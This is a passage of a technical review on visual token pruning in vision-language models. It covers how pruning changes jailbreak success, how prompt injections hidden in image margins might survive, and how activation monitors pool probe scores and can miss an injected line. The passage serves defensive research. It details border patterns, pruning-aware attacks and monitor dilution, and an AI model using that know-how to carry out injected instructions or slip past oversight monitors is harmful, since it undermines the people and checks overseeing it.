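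An experiment by Song and colleagues supports using attention to choose which tokens to keep, because it showed that the most-attended tokens carry evidence the model needs. They removed the tokens with the highest attention and compared the results with random removal. With all 576 tokens, LLaVA-1.5 answered 61.9% of questions about everyday scenes correctly. Removing the 128 most-attended tokens lowered accuracy to 58.5%, while removing 128 at random lowered it to 61.4%. When only 64 tokens were left, accuracy was 38.7% after removing the most-attended tokens and 55.2% after random removal.

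This is compatible with the results of Ma and colleagues. Song and colleagues appear to have used attention in the vision encoder, a different score from FastV's. More importantly, a score can rank useful tokens higher on average and still be wrong for many individual tokens. The model also kept most of its accuracy without its 128 most-attended tokens, so low-attention tokens hold a lot of usable information. An average over thousands of questions cannot show whether pruning will remove the 16 tokens of one footnote.

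### Testing with all tokens and deploying with few

A developer may test a model with all its visual tokens, then turn on pruning to reduce the cost of serving users. Some systems also adjust the fraction of tokens they keep with demand. Zhang and colleagues point out that an input that looks harmless in the original test can still cause a failure when the system is short of computing power.

One study added random noise to images and asked LLaVA and Qwen2.5-VL whether particular objects were present. Noise reduced performance more with pruning than without it, and the difference grew as fewer tokens remained. The study then gave the pruned model the noisy image but made it keep the tokens it would have chosen for the clean one, which restored most of the lost performance. The noise had mainly changed the ranking of the tokens and left most of their content intact.

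Zhang and colleagues also manipulated the ranking by adding a border with a computed pattern. The pattern raised the scores of the border's tokens, so pruning kept them and discarded parts of the picture. A border can therefore do harm just by displacing tokens that the model needs.

To separate the damage done by pruning from the model's other weaknesses, Li and colleagues run every altered image twice, once with all tokens and once after compression, which includes merging tokens as well as discarding them. They count only images that the model handled correctly both ways before the alteration. Each altered image then has one of four outcomes:

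| Answer with all tokens | Answer after compression | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | The alteration had no effect on correctness |
| Right | Wrong | Compression-specific failure |
| Wrong | Wrong | The full model is vulnerable too |
| Wrong | Right | Compression blocked the error |

A *compression-specific failure* is an altered image for which the model answers correctly with all the image's tokens but incorrectly after compression. A single accuracy figure for each version would not reveal these failures, because images that the model gets right only after compression can offset them.

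Li and colleagues then tested whether the choice of tokens causes such failures. They took images on which LLaVA-1.5 failed only with VisionZip and exchanged 7.5% of the tokens that VisionZip had kept intact for the same number that it had not. The total number of tokens and the encoder's output stayed the same:

| Exchange | Failures corrected |
|---|---|
| Random tokens in, random tokens out | 17.4% |
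| Useful tokens in, random tokens out | 33.4% |
| Random tokens in, unhelpful tokens out | 28.0% |
| Useful tokens in, unhelpful tokens out | 42.0% |

With a budget of 64 tokens, the exchange involved only four of the 54 intact tokens, so a few tokens can decide an answer. Nothing else changed, which is good evidence that the selection matters. Developers could not use this exchange as a repair, because Li and colleagues needed the correct answer to work out which tokens were useful. More than half of the failures remained even after the best exchange.

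Such failures are common when someone provokes them deliberately. Li and colleagues made small changes across whole images, with access to the vision encoder but without knowing which compression method the system used. Averaged over four methods, three sets of questions and four token limits, about a fifth of the eligible images produced a compression-specific failure. The same changes made the full model fail 7% of the time. The rate of compression-specific failures rose from 12% with 192 tokens left to 29% with 32, and it was highest for questions about text in photographs. Because these changes covered the whole image, an attack confined to a margin might succeed more or less often.

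The two teams disagree about how well the attack by Zhang and colleagues works. On Zhang and colleagues' own measure of how much an attack depends on pruning, it scored 47.61%, compared with 2.36% for older attacks. In tests by Li and colleagues, it caused compression-specific failures in only about 3% of cases. The teams used different measures and settings, so neither figure is a general estimate of the risk.

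### A defence that stabilises the selection

Song and colleagues found that the attention scores of useful tokens tend to stay steady when an image changes slightly. Among tokens with similar average attention, removing those whose scores fluctuated did less damage than removing the steady ones. Li and colleagues used a similar idea as a defence. They rank the tokens in the original image and in three copies shifted by seven pixels, then keep the tokens with the best average rank. If a token ranks highly only because of a finely tuned pattern, its rank should fall when the image shifts.

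Against an attacker unaware of it, this defence reduced compression-specific failures with VisionZip by about four-fifths, from 18.2% to 3.4%. When Li and colleagues let the attacker take the defence into account, it reduced failures by only a quarter, from 17.0% to 12.7%.

Checking several versions of an image also uses up some of the time that pruning saves. On LLaVA-NeXT, which produces about five times as many visual tokens per image as LLaVA-1.5, the unpruned model took 323 milliseconds per input. Two pruning methods without the check took about 110 milliseconds, while Song and colleagues' method, which runs the encoder on four extra versions of the image, took 233.

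Averaging ranks might even help an attacker who puts an instruction in a footnote. Plain text still shows the same words after a shift of seven pixels, so the footnote's rank may be as stable as that of ordinary content. Averaging counters attempts to manipulate which tokens are kept, but it doesn't distinguish the attacker's instruction from the article above it.

### When the monitor and the model have different tokens

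None of these experiments included an activation monitor, but they show how pruning could give a monitor and the model it oversees different information about the same image.

A monitor that averages probe scores over all 256 visual tokens before pruning gives the line in the margin, which takes up 16 tokens, 6.3% of the weight. If all 16 are among the 57 tokens that survive pruning, the line makes up 28% of the model's remaining visual input, more than four times its weight in the average. If none survive, the monitor may flag text that can barely affect the answer.

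Placing the monitor after pruning brings its input closer to the model's, but the two still differ. FastV keeps every visual token for the first two layers, so text tokens can absorb information from the line and retain it after the line's own tokens are pruned. A monitor that reads only the surviving visual tokens would miss that information. When a method prunes at several layers, a probe at layer 3 also receives a different set of tokens from a probe at layer 20.

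The most serious mismatch arises when developers run the monitor on a separate, unpruned copy of the model. If the model fails only when its tokens are pruned, that copy gives the right answer, and its activations may contain no sign of the failure. Even a perfect probe could then miss the pruned model's mistake. A variable pruning rate causes a similar problem, because an alarm threshold that developers chose with 192 tokens may be wrong when a busy system keeps 32.

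Developers can test for these mismatches by extending the paired method to four runs per image, with and without the suspicious content, each with and without pruning. They would record the model's behaviour and the monitor's score in every run. The monitor has to read activations from the same run that produces the answer, at the pruning rate that users get.

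## Whether pruning removes hostile content or strengthens it

Two studies reached opposite conclusions about whether token pruning, which discards most of an image, protects models against *jailbreaks*, inputs that try to make a model comply with a harmful request it should refuse. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Token-Pruning-Induced Vulnerabilities in VLMs*, found that common pruning methods made jailbreaks more successful. Gu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Token Compression Enhances Robustness of MLLMs*, found that pruning made models refuse more often.

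### Attack success under eight compression methods

Wang and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5 with six selective pruning methods and with random pruning, each of which discarded 75% of the visual tokens. They also tested LLaVA-MQT and LLaVA-Mini, which use learned queries to blend the visual tokens into a few. The table gives the average attack success rate over three collections of jailbreaks and the average score on four tests of ordinary ability, both in percent:

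| Method | Basis for choosing tokens | Share of tokens removed | Attack success | Ordinary ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning | None | 0 | 54.0 | 64.5 |
| Random pruning | Chance | 75 | 52.7 | 63.0 |
| HiPrune | The image alone | 75 | 59.8 | 63.3 |
| PruMerge | The image alone | 75 | 61.9 | 61.1 |
| FasterVLM | The image alone | 75 | 63.2 | 64.3 |
| TRIM | The user's text | 75 | 62.3 | 63.8 |
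| SparseVLM | The user's text | 75 | 62.7 | 61.8 |
| FitPrune | The user's text | 75 | 63.1 | 64.3 |
| LLaVA-MQT | Learned queries | 99.3 | 46.8 | 57.5 |
| LLaVA-Mini | Learned queries | 99.8 | 32.0 | 64.6 |

The six selective pruning methods raised attack success by 6 to 9 percentage points. Random pruning removed just as many tokens without raising attack success, so the increase came from which tokens the selective methods kept.

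The low figures for learned queries are harder to interpret. LLaVA-MQT and LLaVA-Mini are separately trained models, not LLaVA-1.5 with a pruning step added, so differences in training may explain part of the result. A model that receives a whole picture as one visual token may also be unable to read harmful text in it. LLaVA-Mini's good score on questions testing ordinary ability doesn't rule this out, because few of them require reading long passages.

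### How discarding background could strengthen an attack

Wang and colleagues attribute the increase to the softmax, which makes attention weights sum to one. When pruning removes some tokens, the remaining ones take over their weight. Each token contributes *e* raised to the power of its raw attention score. If *S* is the sum of these contributions from hostile image tokens and *N* the sum from all other image tokens, then

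hostile share = S / (S + N)

Suppose hostile tokens receive 10 of 100 units of attention. If pruning removes background tokens that receive 80 units and keeps every hostile token, the hostile share rises to 10 of the remaining 20 units, or 50%. If the pruning method ranks the hostile tokens low and removes them, their share falls to zero.

The formula extends to cases in between. If a fraction *a* of the hostile attention and a fraction *b* of the other attention survive pruning, then

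new hostile share = aS / (aS + bN)

The share rises whenever *a* is larger than *b*. Random pruning keeps both fractions about equal, so the share stays near 10%. If pruning removes half of the hostile attention and 80 units of background attention, the share rises to 5 / (5 + 10), or 33%. An attack can therefore gain a larger share of attention while losing half its tokens, although half a sentence may no longer make sense as an instruction.

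In practice, the effect is probably smaller than in these examples. A method that discards the least-attended tokens removes little attention per token, so it may free far fewer than 80 units. The formula also leaves out text tokens, which also receive attention. If the text holds another 300 units, removing 80 units of background raises the hostile tokens' share of all attention only from 2.5% to 3.1%.

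### How well the evidence supports this explanation

Wang and colleagues tested their explanation by varying how evenly TRIM distributes attention across image tokens. As in the earlier experiments on image classifiers, they divided the raw scores by a temperature before the softmax. Lowering the temperature from 1.9 to TRIM's normal setting of 1.0 concentrated the attention and raised attack success from 58% to 65%.

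This shows that changing how attention spreads over an image can change how often the model complies. But accuracy on science questions also varied, between 60% and 69%. TRIM normally scores 69.5% on those questions, so the lower scores must come from the flattened settings. Flattening may have weakened the attacks partly by making the model worse at using images. It also affected every image token, so the experiment doesn't show that hostile tokens in particular gained weight.

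The researchers also measured how evenly each method spread attention over the image tokens, using entropy:

entropy = −(sum over image tokens j of αⱼ log αⱼ)

Here αⱼ is token *j*'s share of the attention to the image, and higher entropy means the attention is spread more evenly. In their figures for the unpruned model, random pruning and the six selective methods, the correlation between entropy and attack success is −0.88. Most of this correlation comes from the difference between the selective methods and the other two conditions. Among the six selective methods alone, the correlation is −0.45, and FasterVLM had the highest attack success despite the second-highest entropy.

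Removing only the background would be a more direct test. Wang and colleagues report that this raised attack success on one collection, MM-SafetyBench, from 59.4% to 65.9%, while removing the foreground lowered it to 50.0%. However, the background-removal results match TRIM's to the last digit, for both attack success and ordinary accuracy, so they may be TRIM's results rather than independent evidence.

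Another difficulty comes from JailBreakV, one of the three collections. *SafePTR* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2025), a study from an overlapping team, classifies JailBreakV's attacks as text-driven. The harmful request is in the user's prompt, and the picture may be blank, random noise or an ordinary photograph. Pruning still raised attack success on JailBreakV by 2 to 8 percentage points with the five methods for which Wang and colleagues give separate figures. A blank picture has no hostile tokens to strengthen. The harmful pictures in JailBreakV might account for the whole increase, but pruning may also weaken refusals in some other way.

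### Why pruning increased refusals in the other study

The 13.29% improvement that Gu and colleagues report is in percentage points. Averaged over three collections of jailbreaks, refusal rates rose from 20.4% to 33.7% for Qwen2.5-VL and from 15.5% to 24.4% for LLaVA-OneVision. Both models still failed to refuse most of the requests.

Gu and colleagues argue that some visual tokens fit poorly with the language model's representations of text, and that these unfamiliar inputs disrupt its safety training. Their method, OOD-VTP, removes the visual tokens farthest from the "language feature space". This sounds very different from removing tokens with little attention, but they calculate the distance from attention scores:

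distance of visual token j = −(highest attention score that any token in the second half of the user's text gives to j)

A visual token is therefore "far" from language if none of those text tokens gives it much attention. Gu and colleagues also compared the tokens' vectors without using attention, and the discarded tokens were less similar to the text than the retained ones. Still, both studies mostly examined methods that remove low-attention tokens, so the choice between attention and distance from language doesn't explain why their results differ.

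The layer at which pruning happens explains more. FastV, which prunes early in the language model, reduced Qwen2.5-VL's refusals from 19% to 0% on SafeBench, a set of 500 pictures of harmful requests written on a white background. When Gu and colleagues applied FastV's rule at layers 13 to 17 instead, the model refused 29.5% of the requests, compared with 32.5% for OOD-VTP. On another collection, HADES, OOD-VTP worked best at layer 2, where its refusal rate was 30.0%, about the same as FastV's 29.8%. Nearly all of OOD-VTP's average advantage over FastV came from SafeBench.

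By layer 13, the text tokens have already taken in information from the image. In one example, an image contained a written request for help with counterfeit certificates. The model complied after OOD-VTP removed a quarter of the visual tokens, but refused after it removed three-quarters, including many that covered the writing. The refusal mentioned counterfeiting, so the model still had information about the request, either from the few remaining tokens over the writing or from text tokens that had already absorbed it. Late pruning can therefore change the model's response to hostile content without removing the content.

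Gu and colleagues chose the layer separately for each model and collection, using examples outside the final test. The best layers for Qwen2.5-VL were 13, 2 and 11, depending on the collection. With layer 14 used throughout, refusals still rose from 19.0% to 30.5% on SafeBench, but only from 33.7% to 35.6% on MM-SafetyBench. Removing three-quarters of the visual tokens lowered the model's score from 861 to 753 out of 1,000 on a test of reading text in images.

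The studies agree more than their titles suggest. Wang and colleagues used FigStep, which has the same kind of pictures as SafeBench, and found that five pruning methods raised attack success from 51.6% to between 57% and 63%. Similarly, most of the standard methods that Gu and colleagues tested on SafeBench reduced refusals, in some cases to zero. The studies conflict on MM-SafetyBench, where Wang and colleagues found that pruning raised attack success in LLaVA-1.5 from 59.4% to between 66% and 72%, but Gu and colleagues found that FastV slightly increased refusals in both models they tested. The studies used different models, pruning methods and measures of safety, and the published figures aren't enough to determine which of these differences explains the conflict.

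Gu and colleagues also tried attacks that take pruning into account. Li and colleagues describe one of these, CAGE, as targeting tokens that are likely to survive unknown compression settings. With OOD-VTP in place, CAGE lowered accuracy on ordinary questions from 60.5% to 39.7% but did not reduce refusals. A stronger attacker, who knew the pruning rule and could change every pixel by any amount, made the model comply with 32% of harmful requests, compared with 66% when the model had no pruning. An attacker unaware of OOD-VTP made it comply with 14%.

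### Choosing tokens by their distance from a safety instruction

*SafePTR* ranks tokens by content instead of attention. Chen and colleagues feed the model an instruction to answer safely and compare each token's vector with the model's representation of that instruction:

deviation of token j = 1 − cosine similarity(token j, safety instruction)

One defense removes the 10% of image tokens and the 10% of user text tokens that deviate most in two early layers of LLaVA-1.5. It then restores benign features in later layers using a parallel computation in which no tokens were removed. Attack success fell from 51.0% to 1.6% on FigStep and from 52.3% to 1.2% on MM-SafetyBench. The model's score on a test of ordinary ability rose from 30.3 to 32.3, but fell to 24.5 without the restoration step.

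The results fit less well with the claim that fewer than 1% of tokens cause the unsafe behaviour. If that were true, removing the 2.5% of tokens that deviate most should be enough, but FigStep's attack success rate was still 39.4% after that removal. It fell to 4.2% only when the researchers removed 5%. Either the harmful content occupies more tokens than they estimate, or the ranking doesn't put those tokens first.

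*SafePTR* removes tokens from the user's request as well as the image, and its equations suggest that the safety instruction stays in the model's input. Such an instruction can work on its own. AdaShield, a defence that adds one to the prompt, reduced attack success on FigStep to 13.0% in the same tests.

Pale text in the margin would not escape *SafePTR* just because it has low attention scores. But text that tells an agent to choose another product may not deviate much from an instruction to answer safely, because the action isn't harmful in itself. Chen and colleagues also observed large deviations in some background tokens, which could take up places on the list of tokens to remove.

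### Restoring background and moving attention

Wang and colleagues designed a remedy called Safety-Aware Pruning, which runs after an ordinary pruning method has discarded 75% of LLaVA-1.5's visual tokens. It gives each of the 144 remaining tokens a score:

harm score of token j = average attention from the user's text × (1 − cosine similarity(token j, safety instruction))

It treats the ten highest-scoring tokens as likely carriers of harmful content. It then replaces about 14 of the least important remaining tokens with randomly chosen discarded ones and transfers 60% of the ten suspect tokens' attention to these restored tokens.

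Safety-Aware Pruning lowered average attack success from 60–63% to 45–50% across five pruning methods, below the unpruned model's 54.0%. Average scores for ordinary ability changed by less than 1.5 points. Adding it to TRIM raised processing time from 56 to 57 milliseconds, compared with 94 without pruning. Wang and colleagues also report a reduction in attack success of up to 62%, but for a version that also treats the user's text this way. With FasterVLM, that version cut attack success on MM-SafetyBench from 72.0% to 10.3%, while the version limited to image tokens cut it only to 54.6%.

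Most of the drop in attack success came from moving attention. On FigStep with TRIM, attack success fell from 62.2% to 59.2% when the researchers only restored background tokens, to 50.4% when they only moved attention, and to 47.8% when they did both. The small effect of restoring tokens is consistent with the formula for the hostile share, because restoring 14 of 432 discarded tokens should barely change that share.

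The remedy is poorly suited to text in a margin. To rank among the ten suspects, a token must have both a high average attention score and a large deviation, and a line that only a few attention heads attend to may have neither. The random restoration could even bring back part of a hostile line that pruning had removed, though rarely much. If pruning had discarded all 24 tokens of a line that filled the bottom row of LLaVA-1.5's grid, the remedy would restore fewer than one of them on average.

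### Removing the most influential tokens instead

A defence can also reverse the usual ranking and remove the tokens that influence the output most. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Localize and Neutralize*, did this to stop computed patterns. Their score uses the gradient, which measures how strongly a tiny change in one quantity affects another:

influence of visual token j = size of the gradient of |h| with respect to token j

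Here *h* is the vector from which the model computes the first word of its reply. The defence sets the 5% of visual tokens with the highest scores to zero. This reduced the success rate of attacks using an 80- or 100-pixel patch in a fixed position from between 97% and 100% to zero. A much larger patch in a changing position still succeeded 13.6% of the time, down from 48.2%.

The method can target patches that people would barely notice, because it ranks patches by their effect on the model. But it also removes influential tokens from clean images. Qwen2-VL's score on a test of ordinary ability fell from 62.3 to 56.8, and its accuracy on questions about tiny objects in large photographs fell from 67.6% to 61.8%.

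Zhang and colleagues conclude that attacks of this kind depend on a small number of tokens. In the later paper *AVERT*, Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2026) found an effect spread across the whole image. They compared the values that image tokens pass to the text before and after an attack that used a computed pattern, averaged the change over all image tokens, and then removed only that shared shift. This stopped 90% of the successful attacks of one type and 54% of another, while removing a random direction stopped about 8%. If most of an attack's effect comes from a shift shared by every image token, there may be no separate hostile region for pruning to remove.

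Yet in tests by Nguyen and colleagues, zeroing the 5% most influential tokens also stopped nearly all attacks. Computed patterns work only under precise conditions, so several different changes can disrupt them. Stopping an attack by removing tokens therefore doesn't prove that those tokens held the hostile content. Readable text is harder to disrupt, so results for computed patterns may not apply to it.

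### Losing the tokens but keeping the instruction

The formula for the hostile share gives an attack no weight once all its tokens are removed. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?*, found that this can be badly wrong for written instructions in images. They gave Qwen3-VL-8B documents containing a hostile command, either as text or as page images. The command was to add a random code to the answer, either on a new line or in a set format.

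The researchers then prevented every other position in the language model from attending to the tokens that covered the command. They did this in all 36 layers, both while the model processed the document and while it wrote its answer. The table shows how often the model carried out the command exactly, in percent, over 48 documents:

| Tokens blocked | Typed text, new line | Typed text, set format | Page image, new line | Page image, set format |
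|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.6 | 83.3 | 53.1 | 79.2 |
| As many tokens elsewhere | 93.8 | 86.5 | 49.0 | 80.2 |
| Tokens over the command | 0.0 | 0.0 | 46.9 | 76.0 |
| The whole page with the command | Not tested | Not tested | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Blocking the command stopped the attack completely in typed text but barely affected it in images, probably because the vision encoder had already copied the command to other parts of the page. To check this, Liu and colleagues kept the command blocked and replaced the features of the rest of the page with those of a clean page, and the attack stopped working. When they used features from a page whose command contained a different code, the model produced that code, even though it could not attend to the tokens over the command.

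This is direct evidence that a vision encoder can copy a command's exact content, including a random code, to other patches. The research on high-norm tokens had shown such copying only for broad properties, such as the type of object in a photograph. Pruning every token over a footnote might therefore leave the footnote's instruction in tokens that seem to show blank paper or the article.

The experiment blocked attention to only a few tokens, whereas pruning discards most of the image. A method that keeps a quarter of the tokens could discard many of the copies of the text. Whether enough copies remain probably depends on where the encoder puts them and how the pruning method ranks those positions. The experiment also used only one model, and other encoders may spread text less widely.

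### Instructions in a margin

The jailbreak studies provide little evidence about hostile content in the margin, because their hostile content is usually the subject of the picture. In FigStep, harmful text is the only thing in the image. MM-SafetyBench uses generated pictures, harmful text, or pictures with the text as a subtitle. Even a subtitle near the edge differs from hidden text in the margin, because the user's question refers to what the image shows. A pruning method guided by that question would probably keep the subtitle.

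In the formula, *a* is probably high for a jailbreak that the user asks about and low for an injected footnote unrelated to the user's question. The same pruning method could therefore strengthen the jailbreak and remove the footnote. The preference for tokens near the bottom of an image makes the footnote's removal less likely, as do any copies of its content that the encoder has put elsewhere.

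No published study appears to have placed a hostile instruction in a margin, pruned the visual tokens and measured whether the model obeyed. The nearest evidence concerns harmless text. In an example from *How Much Can We Prune?* (2026), a model answered two questions about a car company's banner, one about a year and one about a slogan in small letters. It got both right with all its visual tokens. When tested under each of nine compression methods in turn, it gave the correct year with four and fully answered the slogan question with one. With VisionZip and PruMerge, it gave the wrong year and reproduced none of the slogan.

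One banner can't show how often this happens, but the model read this banner correctly without pruning, unlike the café sign, so compression caused the errors. With two of the methods, the model still gave two of the four words in the correct answer about the slogan. A fragment of hostile text that long could be enough to bias a choice between two products, but not to make an agent call a tool with exact arguments.

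A direct test would place the same instruction in the centre and in each margin, then compare three versions of every image: one with all tokens kept, one with the tokens over the instruction deleted after the encoder, and one with the instruction painted over before the encoder. If the model still followed the instruction when the tokens were deleted but not when it was painted over, the encoder must have copied the instruction into other tokens. Repeating the test with ordinary pruning would show how often those copies survive.

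## How activation monitors combine signals from many image tokens

An activation monitor must make one decision about the whole input, even when its probe scores every token separately. Whether high scores on an injected line in the margin trigger an alarm depends on *pooling*, the rule that turns many token scores into one.

### The pooling rules

McKenzie and colleagues compared six pooling rules for text in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*. Suppose the input has *n* tokens and the probe gives token *j* the score sⱼ = w · xⱼ. The four simplest rules are

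last token = sₙ

mean = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

maximum = the largest of s₁, …, sₙ

maximum of rolling means = the largest average of *T* consecutive scores

The rolling-means method averages token scores within a sliding window of *T* tokens and takes the highest average. McKenzie and colleagues set *T* to 40.

The other two rules are weighted averages:

pooled score = sum over j of weight(j) × value(j)

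weight(j) = exp(aⱼ) / sum over all tokens k of exp(aₖ)

In softmax pooling, the value is the token's score sⱼ, and aⱼ is that score divided by a temperature, so tokens with higher scores get more weight. Attention pooling learns two vectors, a query *q* and a value vector *v*. The query sets the weight through aⱼ = q · xⱼ, and the token's value is v · xⱼ. These weights are the probe's own, separate from the model's internal attention scores. Because *q* and *v* can respond to different things, a token can have a high value and still get very little weight.

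### One line among 576 tokens

Suppose an injected line fills 12 of LLaVA-1.5's 576 visual tokens, which is half of the bottom row of the grid. The probe scores each of these 12 tokens at 5 and each of the other 564 at −1. In a clean image, every token scores −1.

| Pooling rule | Clean image | Image with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | −1 | −0.875 |
| Maximum | −1 | 5 |
| Maximum of rolling means, window of 40 | −1 | 0.8 |
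| Maximum of rolling means, window of 10 | −1 | 5 |
| Softmax, temperature of 5 | −1 | −0.60 |
| Attention, query favours the line | −1 | −0.18 |
| Attention, query disfavours the line | −1 | −0.98 |

For the two attention rows, *a* is 0 for ordinary tokens, and 2 or −2 for the tokens of the line. When the query favours the line, the line's share of the weight is

12e² / (12e² + 564) ≈ 13.6%

and the pooled score is −1 + 6 × 0.136, or about −0.18. When the query disfavours the line, its share falls to 0.3% and the score to −0.98. The plain mean gives the line 2.1% of the weight, so a badly matched query hides the line more thoroughly than no weighting at all. The probe has recognised all 12 tokens, but almost none of that reaches the final score. This could happen if, for example, the important content in the training images was always large and central.

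Whether a monitor can detect the line's 0.125 increase in the mean depends on how much the mean varies between clean images. If token scores varied independently with a standard deviation of 1, the mean of 576 scores would have a standard deviation of 1/24, or about 0.042. The line's increase would then be three standard deviations, large enough to notice. But patches of the same image resemble one another, and a page of print may score differently from a photograph throughout, so the mean may vary more than this. If the means of clean images typically differ by 0.3, an increase of 0.125 is too small to distinguish from that variation.

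### The price of taking the maximum

The maximum does not dilute the line at all, but a single mistaken token can set off the alarm. If each clean token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of scoring above the threshold, and the tokens are independent, then

chance of a false alarm = 1 − 0.9999⁵⁷⁶ ≈ 5.6% per image

Over a task with 50 screenshots, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 94%. To keep the false-alarm rate at 1% per image, the operators would need a threshold that only about one in 57,000 clean tokens exceeds, and a higher threshold misses more attacks. The real rate would probably be lower than calculated, because mistakes tend to cluster in neighbouring patches and in successive screenshots of the same page.

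Rolling means are a compromise. With a window of 10, one clean token that scores 5 raises the pooled score only to −0.4, while the injected line still raises it to 5, so a threshold of 0 would separate the two cases.

However, tokens that are next to each other in an image can be far apart in the sequence, which usually runs row by row. If the same 12 tokens formed a block two tokens wide and six rows high in a side margin, a window of 10 would contain only two of them and would score 0.2. A square window of three by three patches could contain six of them and would score 3. Rolling windows designed for text may therefore need to be two-dimensional for images.

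### Which rule works best for text

McKenzie and colleagues trained probes to detect "high-stakes" conversations, in which a model's reply could contribute to serious harm. They trained the probes on synthetic conversations and tested them on six other datasets. Attention, softmax and mean pooling worked best, with only small differences between them. Last-token pooling consistently performed poorly. Max pooling and taking the maximum of rolling means came close to the best methods only on medical data, where a few specific words may have determined whether a conversation was high-stakes.

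These results favour averaging, but they don't show which rule works best for an injected line. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the stakes of a conversation often depend on all of its words, but an injected line takes up only a few tokens. Their attention probe also failed as in the −0.98 example. In a request involving a signal jammer, the probe gave the word "jammer" a high value but put most of its weight on "research" and "purposes", so it classified the request as low-stakes. Putting a harmful request inside a harmless one could also lower the score.

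Other work on text also finds no single best rule. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) tested probes for environmental, social and governance topics. Last-token pooling was best for the environmental task, and maximum pooling was best for the other two. Maximum pooling in that study takes the largest value across tokens for each position in the activation vector, rather than the highest token score. The pooled vector can therefore combine values from many tokens, and in an image the high-norm background tokens might supply several of them.

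Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, also found that the best rule depends on the behaviour and the data. They excluded the fixed markers around each message, which made up 53% of the tokens in a training example and diluted the pooled signal. The equivalent for images would be to exclude blank patches, but this risks discarding part of the signal, because a vision encoder can copy an instruction into tokens that cover blank paper.

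### Dilution in long prompts

The most detailed evidence on dilution comes from Kramár and colleagues, who trained their cyberattack probes on short prompts and then tested them on very long ones. They placed each harmful request before, after or between large amounts of ordinary code. The ordinary prompts used for comparison averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

Their first replacement for softmax weighting was *MultiMax*. It passes each activation through a small network, which produces a vector yⱼ, and then takes a separate maximum for each of several value vectors, or heads:

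MultiMax score = sum over heads h of the largest vₕ · yⱼ

The probe they selected for further experiments combines attention weighting with rolling windows. For a window of ten tokens that ends at position *t*, one head computes

window score(t) = sum of exp(aⱼ) × value(j) / sum of exp(aⱼ), with both sums over the ten tokens

The monitor uses the highest window score. In the example with 576 tokens, a window that lies entirely within the injected line scores 5 even if the query gives more weight to tokens outside the line, because the window contains none of them. The query can still lower the score of a window that contains only part of the line.

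The table shows how the designs performed. The overall error combines results from nine tests, including short prompts, conversations and jailbreaks, and weights false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as missed attacks.

| Pooling | Long attacks missed | False alarms on ordinary long prompts | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.2% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.5% |
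| Maximum of a moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 8.6% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.8% | 5.4% |
| MultiMax with 20 heads | 0.0% | 82.1% | 38.1% |
| Attention within rolling windows | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.4% |

The mean missed nearly every attack. The maximum found nearly all of them but raised many more false alarms, especially with 20 heads, because each head can pick out a misleading token. Results for MultiMax probes varied widely between training runs, so the exact figures in those rows are uncertain. The rolling design kept most of the benefit of the maximum with far fewer false alarms. It beat the ordinary attention probe in more than 99.6% of the resampled comparisons.

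In tests by Kramár and colleagues, the attention probe raised no false alarms on ordinary long prompts but missed 88% of the attacks. This is the opposite of the problem they describe, which is that softmax weighting makes the probe trigger too often on long prompts. They set all the alarm thresholds on short prompts, so some of the misses may come from a threshold that was too high for long ones. The published error rates do not show how well the probe ranked attacks above ordinary prompts.

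The last row of the table shows that attention pooling can learn to handle long prompts when its training data includes them, but including them raised the cost of training 22-fold. An automated search, in which a language model repeatedly rewrote the probe's code, reached an overall error of 2.5% using only short training prompts. The designs it found resembled MultiMax.

Taking the maximum has no general advantage when there is little dilution. On 12 ordinary text classification datasets, where training and test examples came from the same source, attention pooling had a median AUC of 0.975, compared with 0.969 for MultiMax.

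All of these results are for text, and applying them to images is an inference. Pooling uses the same arithmetic for images, but the amount of dilution differs. A 500-token request in a 900,000-token prompt makes up less than 0.06% of the input, while the 12-token line makes up 2.1% of its image. Averaging over one image should therefore hide much less than averaging over a very long prompt. But a monitor that averages over an agent's whole history could dilute the line about as much as the long prompt dilutes the request, because the line makes up only 0.04% of the visual tokens in 50 screenshots of 576 tokens each.

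### Comparisons on images

Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, compared mean and attention pooling directly on images. Their probes had to tell whether a picture contained one particular object, such as a red square, among as many as 40 other coloured shapes. Each picture produced 256 visual tokens. The table gives accuracy on new pictures, where guessing would get 50%:

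| Model | Mean pooling | Attention pooling |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 88.3% | 99.9% |
| InternVL2.5 8B | 73.2% | 98.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 88.8% | 98.7% |

Attention pooling was clearly better than averaging at finding a small object in a crowded picture, but dilution may not explain the whole difference. Many of the other objects shared the target's colour or shape, and averaging can confuse a red square with a red circle next to a blue square.

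The attention probe in this experiment used the same learned vector to set the weights and to compute the values, so a token that looked like the target automatically got more weight. The general design uses separate vectors, so a probe can recognise a token and still give it less weight, as happened with "jammer". The advantage of attention pooling might therefore be less dependable in that design. The test images also closely resembled the training images, and coloured shapes on a white background are much simpler than a web page.

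Li and colleagues compared pooling rules on something closer to an attack, in their tests of a web agent that ran on Qwen2.5-VL. They added visible banners with instructions to screenshots and trained a separate probe for each way of reading the activations:

| Activations given to the probe | AUC |
|---|---|
| Visual tokens, weighted by the model's own attention | 0.999 |
| Mean of all visual tokens | 0.988 |
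| Last visual token | 0.985 |
| First text token after the image | 0.968 |
| A randomly chosen text token | 0.578 |

Averaging barely weakened the signal in this test. The test included only 20 attacked screenshots, so the differences between the top four rows are too small to rank them reliably.

The result fits the arithmetic better than it may seem. For a linear probe, scoring the average activation gives the same number as averaging the token scores:

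w · (x₁ + … + xₙ)/n = (w · x₁ + … + w · xₙ)/n

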